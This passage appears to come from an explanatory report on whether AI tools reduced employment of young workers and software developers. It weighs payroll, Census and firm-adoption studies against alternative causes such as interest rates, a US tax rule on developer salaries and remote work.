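This does not rule out layoffs. Separations include both dismissals and resignations, and people resign less often when there are few jobs to go to. Suppose that 30 of a firm's 100 young workers used to resign each year and five were laid off. If 18 now resign and ten are laid off, separations have fallen from 35 to 28 although layoffs have doubled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. For graduates looking for a first job, though, the hiring rate matters most, and it has fallen whether or not layoffs have risen.

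### What happened to pay

There is little sign that young workers' base pay has fallen after adjusting for inflation, as it might have if employers wanted fewer of them. Average pay can mislead, though, because when a firm stops hiring beginners, its remaining workers are longer-serving and better paid, so the average rises even if nobody gets a raise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues look separately at pay for people who stayed with the same firm and for new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, and this held at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear connection with exposure. Both differences are small compared with the employment gap of about 20 points.

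Software developers are a partial exception. Pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew a little faster than for older developers after ChatGPT came out, although the difference had narrowed by mid-2026. Firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners first, which would raise average pay in the younger group. The records also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can make up a good part of a developer's income at a technology firm, so they would not show a cut in the share grants offered to graduates.

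### Government surveys and records

The ADP sample has a higher proportion of large firms and manufacturers than the economy as a whole. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% nationally. Firms that stay in business and keep the same payroll provider for five years probably do better than average.

The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, can be used to check the ADP figures up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, among all employed people aged 22 to 25, employment grew by 2.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. The margin of error runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so there may have been no gap. In the ADP sample, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

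The difference between the sources is concentrated in certain industries. The table gives the gap for full-time employees, the group closest to ADP's.

| Industry, workers aged 22 to 25 | Gap in the Census survey | Gap in the ADP sample |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −1.9 points | −13.2 points |
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | +5.7 | −3.7 |
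| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, which include the software industry. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs in these industries fell by 8% in the Census survey and by 6% in the ADP sample. These industries employ a third of the young workers in the ADP sample but only about a fifth of those in the Census survey, which helps explain why ADP's overall gap is larger. The sources disagree most about schools, hospitals and government offices.

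Some of that disagreement may come from how the survey is weighted. Each respondent stands for a number of people, and in 2024 the Census Bureau changed those numbers after improving its estimates of immigration. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages between years rather than totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues count each respondent equally, the overall gap for full-time employees grows from 1.9 points to 4.2, still far below ADP's. They conclude that the size of ADP's gap seems specific to their sample and warn against applying it to the whole economy. The 19% is probably too high for American office workers in general. There is less reason to doubt the payroll figures for the industries that employ most developers, at least up to 2024.

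*You're (Not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, offers another check using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover nearly all private employers because they draw on the records that firms must file for unemployment insurance. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Tucker found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of the trends may have begun earlier. These records aren't limited to firms that use ADP, but they list a worker's industry and not the occupation, so they count a young programmer at a hospital under health care and a receptionist at a software company under software. Tucker's results therefore support the general pattern of age and exposure but don't give a figure for developers.

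The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, using the Current Population Survey, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) that allowed for other differences between occupations also found no evidence of a relationship. These results seem to contradict the payroll study, but they cover workers of all ages. In the payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed quintiles, so young workers in exposed jobs made up about 4% of the total. A 19% shortfall among them amounts to less than 1% of all employment over three and a half years, so both sets of results can be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report no sign of widespread job losses.

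### More developers, fewer programmers

In Bessen's count, the number of developers of all ages has grown by over 400,000 to 2.5 million, but the number of the youngest developers could still have fallen. If 150,000 of the original 2.1 million were aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, there would be 30,000 fewer young developers. The total would still reach 2.5 million if the number of older developers grew by 22%.

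Vacancies have fallen while total employment has risen. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) report in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Associated Press) that software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 and are now far lower. Firms can employ more developers while advertising fewer jobs if their current developers stay longer, and the fall in separations suggests that many do.

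*AI and Entry-Level Jobs* (Laurent, 2026) cites a much gloomier figure from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which found that employment of programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of software developers fell by only 0.3%. People often use the two words interchangeably, but US official statistics treat them as separate occupations. Computer programmers write and test code from someone else's specifications. Software developers work out what users need, then design and build the program. In the online shop, a developer would decide where to store the second delivery address, and a programmer would only turn that decision into code.

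Coding assistants are best at programming in this narrow sense, so a steeper fall in computer programmer jobs is plausible. The occupation is also much smaller than software development. In the ADP sample, systems software developers were the seventh-largest of the most exposed occupations in October 2022, and computer programmers were the 34th. A headline that "programming jobs" have fallen by more than a quarter leaves out most people who program for a living.

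Programmers are not necessarily juniors, either. A 55-year-old who maintains a bank's accounting system from written instructions can be a programmer, while a graduate hired as a "software engineer" is normally a developer. Employers can also move people between the categories without changing their work. If a firm retitles 20 programmers as software engineers, the statistics may record 20 lost programming jobs and 20 new developers. The 27.5% does not measure how many young developers have lost work, and it probably includes some people who only changed title.

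### Graduates without jobs

Hollingsworth and Forster also report that the unemployment rate among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job. The rate depends on the number of graduates looking for work as well as the number of jobs, and the number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024.

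There are three times as many recent computing graduates as ten years ago, and their unemployment rate is 7%, so far more of them must have jobs of some kind. Official unemployment figures count only people who have no job and are looking for one, so a graduate who works in a café while applying for developer jobs counts as employed. The rate could therefore understate how many have failed to get into the profession, and it is a poor guide to how many developer jobs have disappeared. Some of the difficulty is common to all new graduates. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, an NPR report (Gaines, 2026), cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that young people with new degrees have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general.

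The number of people training as developers rose until at least 2024, so a shortage of trainees doesn't explain the fall in young developers on payrolls, and the cause may lie with employers. Enrolment has since dropped. By spring 2026, computing enrolment at four-year colleges had fallen by 8.4%, according to the Associated Press, and figures reported by Business Standard in October put the fall in undergraduate numbers that autumn at more than 12%. Once these smaller classes graduate, the unemployment rate could improve even if employers create no extra jobs.

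The ADP payroll sample may leave out some graduates because of where they now work. Colleges told Hollingsworth and Forster that most of their graduates eventually get jobs, but increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI rather than at technology giants. Jack Zemke, who studied computer science at Tulane University, sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote the use of AI. A year later he moved to an AI startup. If that startup is less than five years old, the ADP sample does not include him. It would also leave out Collins Kibet, a graduate from Kenya who could not find an employer and founded his own software company.

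Nobody knows how many cases like these there are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small clients. They acknowledge that some of the beginners missing from their data may be working at firms it doesn't cover. If so, their study would overstate the job losses, but it would still correctly show that larger, established companies have taken on fewer beginners.

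### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found the same pattern by age in Denmark's official registers, but their firm-level results did not link it to employers who encouraged AI use. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings make it less likely that the American pattern appears only because of which companies are ADP clients. They are weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because these countries also went through the pandemic, a hiring boom and a sharp rise in interest rates at about the same time.

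## Whether something other than AI explains the decline

Most of the evidence that AI has cost young workers jobs comes from comparing occupations. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. After November 2022, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell behind employment of young workers in other occupations.
2. Without AI, it would not have fallen behind.
3. Therefore AI caused the shortfall.

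ADP's payroll records support the claim that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations fell behind, at least for larger firms. It is harder to establish that it would have kept pace without AI. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs. They employ more graduates and are easier to do from home than other occupations, and many are in industries such as software and finance. Anything else that hurt such jobs in the same years could have caused some or all of the shortfall.

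Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several other explanations by adding controls, which compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones that are similar in some other respect, such as the share of workers with a degree. They call their results descriptive, not causal. The table starts from the 17.9-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. This gap is measured differently from the headline 19%.

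| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Share of postings offering remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

If the decline began before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT cannot have caused its start. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment benefit records to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to be claiming. Office workers are normally much less likely to claim than construction workers, for example, but that gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the likelihood of claiming in AI-exposed groups levelled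 off.

Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of new jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with its share of all new jobs. If a class took 20% of all the jobs started in a given month but only 18% of those in the most exposed occupations, it was 10% under-represented. This measure followed nearly the same path for the classes of 2013 to 2020 in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 dropped below that path before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in the best-paid jobs, which points to a general weakness in graduate hiring.

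The benefit records are less informative about developers because they group them with all other computer and mathematical occupations. In most states, that group's unemployment risk did not rise after ChatGPT's release, but it did in California and Washington, where much of the American software industry is based. Frank and colleagues accept that the timing does not rule out a contribution from AI in those two states.

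The payroll records also contain an earlier decline. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hit office jobs less hard than others. They then lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 took the exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position.

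The end of the pandemic hiring boom could therefore explain the first 13 points. If it explained everything, the fall should have stopped at the old level in late 2022, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, but it went on for more than three years. Firms may have hired too many people during the boom, though. Those people have been slow to leave, and a company with plenty of 27-year-olds may not need many 22-year-olds. To explain the continued fall, this overhiring would also have to extend well beyond technology, because leaving out technology firms reduces the gap only from 19.3 points to 16.6 in the sample of firms with records since 2021.

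On average, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations lost about 13 points in the nearly two and a half years before the release and 17 or 18 in the three and a half years after it, or roughly five points a year in both periods. This makes it hard to treat the release as the start of the decline. The remaining question is whether AI prolonged a decline that would otherwise have ended.

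### Interest rates

The best-known alternative explanation is higher interest rates, proposed by two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*. Google sells AI tools and has an interest in AI not being blamed for graduate unemployment, but anyone can check their argument against public dates. The US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate rises in four decades in March 2022. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and make projects that pay off years later less attractive to invest in. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began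 to rise.

A general hiring freeze can also shrink the youngest group of workers the most, even if employers aren't singling out beginners. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds left and the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

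Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, but Westby and colleagues found that junior developer postings fell 14 to 15% more than senior ones. The two teams studied different occupations and defined "junior" differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet used a label that the data company Lightcast infers from job titles and descriptions, while Westby and colleagues used the years of experience requested.

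Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Occupations more exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changed the gap from 17.9 points to 17.8.

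That near-identical figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates come from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect how goods-producing industries respond. They may not capture how the 2022 rises affected software companies, and they don't separate young workers from older ones.

There are better reasons to doubt that interest rates explain the whole gap. It kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The ageing effect could account for some of the gap among 22-to-25-year-olds, because graduates tend to enter exposed jobs at 22 or later, so a hiring freeze hits them within that age group, whereas people in other jobs have often started by then. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations where few people have degrees, and this difference in starting age matters less for those groups.

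Frank and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using data on benefit claims. When they allow exposed occupations to respond to the Federal Reserve's interest rate, no significant effect of ChatGPT's release remains. But rates were low until spring 2022 and high for most of the following three years, so the rise in rates roughly coincided with ChatGPT's release. A statistical model can separate their effects only by using a few months of 2022 and the later rate cuts.

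Tucker (2026) gives an intermediate estimate in *You're (not) Hired*, the Census Bureau study of employers' unemployment insurance filings. Interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to mid-2025. If the same share applied to the 18-point payroll gap, interest rates would account for up to four or five points. Tucker found no evidence that the shocks explain the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed firms.

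Hiring has also been slow in general. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young people's worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings overall, and a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly for new graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. Both findings concern young people as a whole. A general slump explains why they are struggling, but it explains the gap between AI-exposed and other occupations only if it hit the exposed ones harder.

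### The tax on developers' salaries

One alternative explanation, a change in US tax law, applies to software in particular. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Before that, they could deduct the full cost at once.

Suppose a software firm earns $1 million a year, spends $900,000 on developers and pays 21% tax on its profit. Under the old rule, its taxable profit was $100,000 and its tax $21,000. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, its taxable profit is $820,000 and its tax $172,200, more than the $100,000 it has left after paying its developers. The actual rule was harsher, allowing only a tenth in the first year. The firm deducts the rest in later years, and if salaries stay steady, the overlapping deductions eventually total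 $900,000 a year again. The rule therefore caused a cash squeeze that was worst at the start and then faded. Congress restored immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025.

Frank and colleagues raise this as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment. The hypothesis fits the timing of the fall in developer postings, but not the wider pattern. The gap in the payroll data remains when technology firms and computer occupations, which the rule affected most, are excluded. The gap also kept widening for a year after Congress changed the rule, though firms may take time to start hiring again. The rule applies equally to senior and junior salaries, so it gives firms a reason to employ fewer developers but no obvious reason to prefer experienced ones.

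### Remote work

Remote work does offer a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. In their model, a junior's value to the firm depends on the profit the junior brings in now and the chance of becoming a senior later:

value of a junior = (yearly profit + promotion rate × value of a senior) / (discount rate + promotion rate + leaving rate)

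Suppose a junior brings in $5,000 a year after salary and the cost of seniors' time, and a senior is worth $200,000. If 30% of juniors become seniors each year, 15% leave and the firm discounts the future at 5%, a junior is worth $65,000 / 0.5, or $130,000. If remote work cuts the promotion rate to 20% and adds $10,000 a year in supervision costs, a junior's value falls to $35,000 / 0.4, or $87,500. In the model, firms hire juniors and seniors in proportion to their value if both cost the same to recruit, so juniors' share of new hires would fall from 39% to 30%.

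Field research by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, cited by Lambert and Schindler, provides direct evidence that distance affects programmers. Engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback and wrote better code, and younger and newer engineers gained most.

Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be those where employers offer remote work more often. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations on both measures, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both. A study that measures only AI exposure could therefore attribute to AI an effect of remote work.

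Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires, taken mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, taken separately, predicted similar falls in juniors' share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same analysis on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result.

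| Data | Exposure | Change in juniors' share of hires, estimated alone | Estimated with the other exposure included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online profiles, 2023–2025 | Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| Online profiles, 2023–2025 | AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |
| ADP payrolls, 2025 | Remote work | −0.32 points | +0.59 points |
| ADP payrolls, 2025 | AI | −1.06 points | −1.52 points |

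Each figure is the change associated with one standard deviation more exposure, measured from 2017–2019 for profiles and from 2019 for payrolls. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical occupation is from the average.

The methods are nearly identical, so most of the difference must come from the data. The definition of "junior" may also matter. Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seniority code, which depends partly on job titles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. If employers with remote staff gave beginners more senior titles, the share of juniors would fall in the profiles but not in the payroll records. Neither result is clearly better. In the payroll data, exposed occupations already differed by 0.59 points in 2018, years before ChatGPT, so estimates of around a point deserve some caution.

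Lambert and Schindler also matched firms with similar mixes of occupations and compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 with those that had not. The share of beginners, both among new hires and in postings, later fell by about one point more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. They have no comparable measure of which firms adopted AI, and they do not claim to have ruled out a large effect of AI on the labour market. Remote work also looks less important in the payroll study's main comparison, where holding it constant reduces the gap only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists.

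Remote work may have contributed to the decline partly by making junior jobs easier for AI to take over. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic separated these jobs into distinct tasks and put them in a form that machines could read. In the online shop, a junior who used to learn about the apostrophe fault by overhearing a conversation would, once everyone worked from home, get a written ticket with steps to reproduce it, which an AI agent could use just as well. If Deming is right, some of the effect that researchers attribute to remote work is a reason AI could take over the tasks, so the decline can't be cleanly divided between the two.

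### Weaker graduates, or AI's own route

Workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between about 16 and 19 when the pandemic closed schools. If they learned less, employers might have become more reluctant to hire them, especially for jobs that require a degree. Unlike interest rates, weaker learning would explain why the decline affected only the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility. They cannot measure the ability of each year's graduates, so they control for the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree in 2017.

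Controlling for the share of graduates in a job changes the result more than any other control. It cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1, which is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The share of graduates may be a confounder, meaning something that goes along with AI exposure and independently affects jobs. In that case, the control removes a distortion, and 9.1 is closer to AI's real effect. Or the share may be a channel through which AI has its effect. Generative AI is good at the codified knowledge that a degree provides, so it should most affect jobs that rely on degrees. Comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates then removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

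If a drug lowers blood pressure by helping people lose weight, comparing only patients of the same weight will make it look useless. If instead heavier patients were just more likely to receive the drug, that comparison would be the right one. A doctor cannot tell from the numbers alone which situation applies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range, but the uncertainty is wider. With all three controls, the estimate is 8.0 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain. The estimate is not statistically significant, but the data cannot rule out the original gap either. Part of the uncertainty comes from a lack of comparable jobs, since graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

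In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed ones. Graduates' poor preparation can hardly explain that. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. This is some evidence against the AI explanation, because if AI were the cause, the most exposed graduate jobs should have done clearly worse than the others. Software development almost certainly belongs to this second group, so young developers' losses may owe more to a weak market for graduates than the headline comparison suggests.

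### Whether the early tools were good enough

AI may not have been able to do juniors' work when the decline began, even if it can now. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half of the fall in young employment among software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. For AI to have caused that, firms would have had to decide within those months that a chatbot could replace beginners, connect it to their systems, secure their data and reorganise the work. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT into their own software in March 2023, and released the version with security guarantees for businesses that August. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

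A firm that expects AI to do the work soon can stop hiring without having replaced anyone, but there is little evidence that many firms did this. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. The objection is weaker for developers, whose firms could already buy Copilot, though they could not yet give it a bug to fix.

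Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who conducted the payroll study, reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that once they allow for whatever affected each firm as a whole in a given month, the decline in jobs exposed to AI becomes significant only in 2024. They think the earlier falls were at least partly due to other factors, and they attribute the steep fall among young developers to several causes. Most of 2022 and 2023 therefore no longer counts as evidence that AI caused the decline, but AI is a more plausible cause from 2024, when firms had better tools and had had time to adopt them.

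The same objection applies to the fall in hiring that Tucker found right after ChatGPT's release, since a fall that early is harder to attribute to firms using the tool. According to *You're (not) Hired*, that fall in hiring was the main reason employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries and states was down 12% after ten quarters.

The later decline also does not follow AI exposure exactly. In the within-firm estimates, it is larger in the second most exposed fifth of occupations than in the most exposed fifth. If exposure alone drove the losses, the most exposed fifth should have the larger decline, though the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be chance.

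### Losses where AI does the task

The payroll study's best evidence that AI explains the decline concerns how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether they automate work or complement it, and matches them to the tasks of each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these records to estimate together how employment changed with each kind of use and with the overall amount of use.

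| Age | Change in employment for each standard deviation more automating use |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% |

Only the figures for the two youngest groups are statistically significant. Complementary use was not significantly associated with young workers' employment, but it was associated with 2.4% growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The figure for the youngest workers was −8.4% when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude records from later months, so the result does not depend on one batch of conversations.

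None of the rival explanations predicts this pattern. Higher interest rates, for example, give firms no reason to cut beginners' jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude but keep them where people use it as a helper. However, this calculation doesn't control for education, remote work or interest rates, so it is unknown whether the result would hold under the control that halves the main gap. People may also hand over whole tasks most often in routine work that firms were already moving abroad or giving to older software, and some of the people doing this may be juniors who still have jobs.

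Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell by about 19% in the states with the highest Claude use relative to their workforce, and least in the states with the lowest use. States with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology companies and remote workers, so this comparison has much the same weakness as the one between occupations.

### The same result without developers

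Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the payroll gap (19.0 points without them and 19.3 with them, in the sample of firms with records since 2021), so neither the technology slump nor the tax rule can have produced it. The payroll study's main result alone also can't show how developers fared, because the gap would be almost the same if young developers had done well.

Developers were subject to nearly all the rival causes at once. Their employers had expanded quickly in the pandemic, faced higher interest rates and a new tax rule in the same year, and let more of their staff work from home than most employers did. Removing developers from the sample rules out some of these causes for receptionists and accountants, but not for developers. Comparing developers with other occupations can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, because developers rank near the top for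 both. Isolating the effect of AI requires comparing employers of developers that faced the same economy but got AI tools at different times, as Raymond and Dillon did by using the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub as a natural experiment.

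## What happened at firms that adopted AI coding tools

Comparing firms that bought an AI coding tool with firms that did not can mislead, because firms choose whether to buy and the buyers differ from other firms. Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's licensing records to identify which of 5,414 firms bought Copilot and when. In September 2022, a few months before Copilot's enterprise release, the 3,368 eventual buyers had an average of 10,754 employees, compared with 4,218 at the other firms. The buyers' workforces had grown by 10.5% in a year, about twice as fast as the others'.

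Simple comparisons between firms that bought Copilot and other firms give contradictory results about AI's effect on jobs. Relative to the other firms, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% after ChatGPT's release, while their technical staff grew by almost 7%. Both results come largely from the hiring boom of 2021, which was stronger at the firms that later bought Copilot. For example, a firm that usually hires 20 developers a year might hire 40 in 2021 and then go back to 20. Its hiring would have halved and its staff would be larger than before the boom, even if AI had no effect.

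### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger inferred adoption from job advertisements because they had no purchase records. They searched 199 million postings from 281,111 US firms for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", which appeared in about 603,000. They then used a language model to pick out the roughly 132,000 that sought someone to build generative AI into a firm's work, a role they call "GenAI integrator". They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such job by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters made up under 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

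From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and by mid-2024 it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment grew faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years. The junior losses were concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the study covers every occupation and has no separate figure for software.

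Adopters hired fewer juniors, and fewer of their juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that each adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, which they describe as a reduction of about 80% from the pre-2023 average of 5.06. That average appears to cover all the firms in the sample, most of them small. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is a fall of about 27%. That also fits the employment result. Junior separations fell by about 1.1 a quarter, so the net shortfall was about three juniors a quarter, or 17 over six quarters. For an adopter with about 225 juniors, that is a fall of nearly 8%.

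The postings also give some evidence of how the work changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to list the tasks in 355,000 postings from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' junior postings, but not in their senior postings, compared with those of other firms. The result is borderline statistically significant. They found no sign that juniors were taking over tasks from seniors, which is one way better tools might have helped beginners.

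The main difficulty is that junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had posted their first integrator job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior tasks and cut hiring in advance, because not hiring people costs less than dismissing them later. If those expectations were too high, some of the jobs could come back.

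A second analysis aligned firms by the date of their first integrator posting. Junior employment was steady for the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption mattered, but it fits poorly with the explanation that the early decline came from firms cutting hiring in advance. If they had, junior employment should have started to fall before the first posting.

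Higher interest rates might also have hit adopters harder. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier changes in interest-rate policy, but their test covers 2015 to 2021, when rates never rose as much as they did in 2022. Their comparison of juniors with seniors inside the same firm and quarter is more persuasive, since a shock to the whole firm affects both.

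The study also counts a firm as a non-adopter if its developers use AI heavily through tools such as Copilot but it has never advertised for an AI specialist. This would usually make the measured effect too small. The firms it counts as adopters were reorganising their work around AI, and what happened to their juniors may not happen at firms that only bought licences.

### Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots

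For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, has answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked these answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation, and compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with workplaces that did not.

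The study found no difference in total hours worked, hiring, departures or wage bills. Its estimates for hours are precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. However, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that had taken some initiative on AI said it had given them new tasks, such as checking its output.

Early-career workers' employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, including software development, much as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Between October 2022 and December 2024, early-career workers' share of employment in these occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. The estimates rule out an additional fall of more than about a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged them,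 chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall drop (0.43 × 0.33).

Humlum and Vestergaard call that a small fraction of the decline, although 0.14 out of 0.6 is nearly a quarter. They suggest the rest may be due to the wider economy, or to hiring freezes at firms that expected AI to replace people, including firms that had not adopted it.

The Danish comparison is a weak test for coding tools. The survey asked about chatbots in general, and the estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so the study can't exclude a substantial effect on young developers. The two groups of workplaces also differ less than their labels suggest, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. In the first version of the study (2025), chatbots saved users an average of only about 3% of their working time, which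 gives a firm little reason to change whom it hires.

### What executives report

Company surveys also find little effect on employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and an Australian university put identical questions to firms, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

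The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives probably know whether they have laid people off because of AI, but they are less likely to know how many graduates they would have hired without it. A shift from junior to senior hires would also not show up in answers about total employment.

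### Contract dates set before Copilot existed

Firms that buy AI coding tools differ from other firms. To get around this problem, Raymond and Dillon, of MIT and Microsoft Research, used the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub. All the firms already used GitHub's platform, and together they employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of US programmers.

Each firm's purchasing staff and GitHub's salespeople regularly review its contract, about once a year on average, to adjust the number of licences and discuss new products. A firm could buy Copilot at any time, but outside a review it had to bring together the lawyers, security experts and budget holders who were already involved in reviews. Even before Copilot, the share of firms adding ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

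GitHub's records from December 2022 show when each firm's next review was due. Copilot for enterprises came out the following month, so no firm had chosen its date with Copilot in mind. A firm with a review in February 2023 could buy Copilot more easily than one with a review in October. Raymond and Dillon compare hiring at firms that have reached their review with hiring in the same month at firms that have not.

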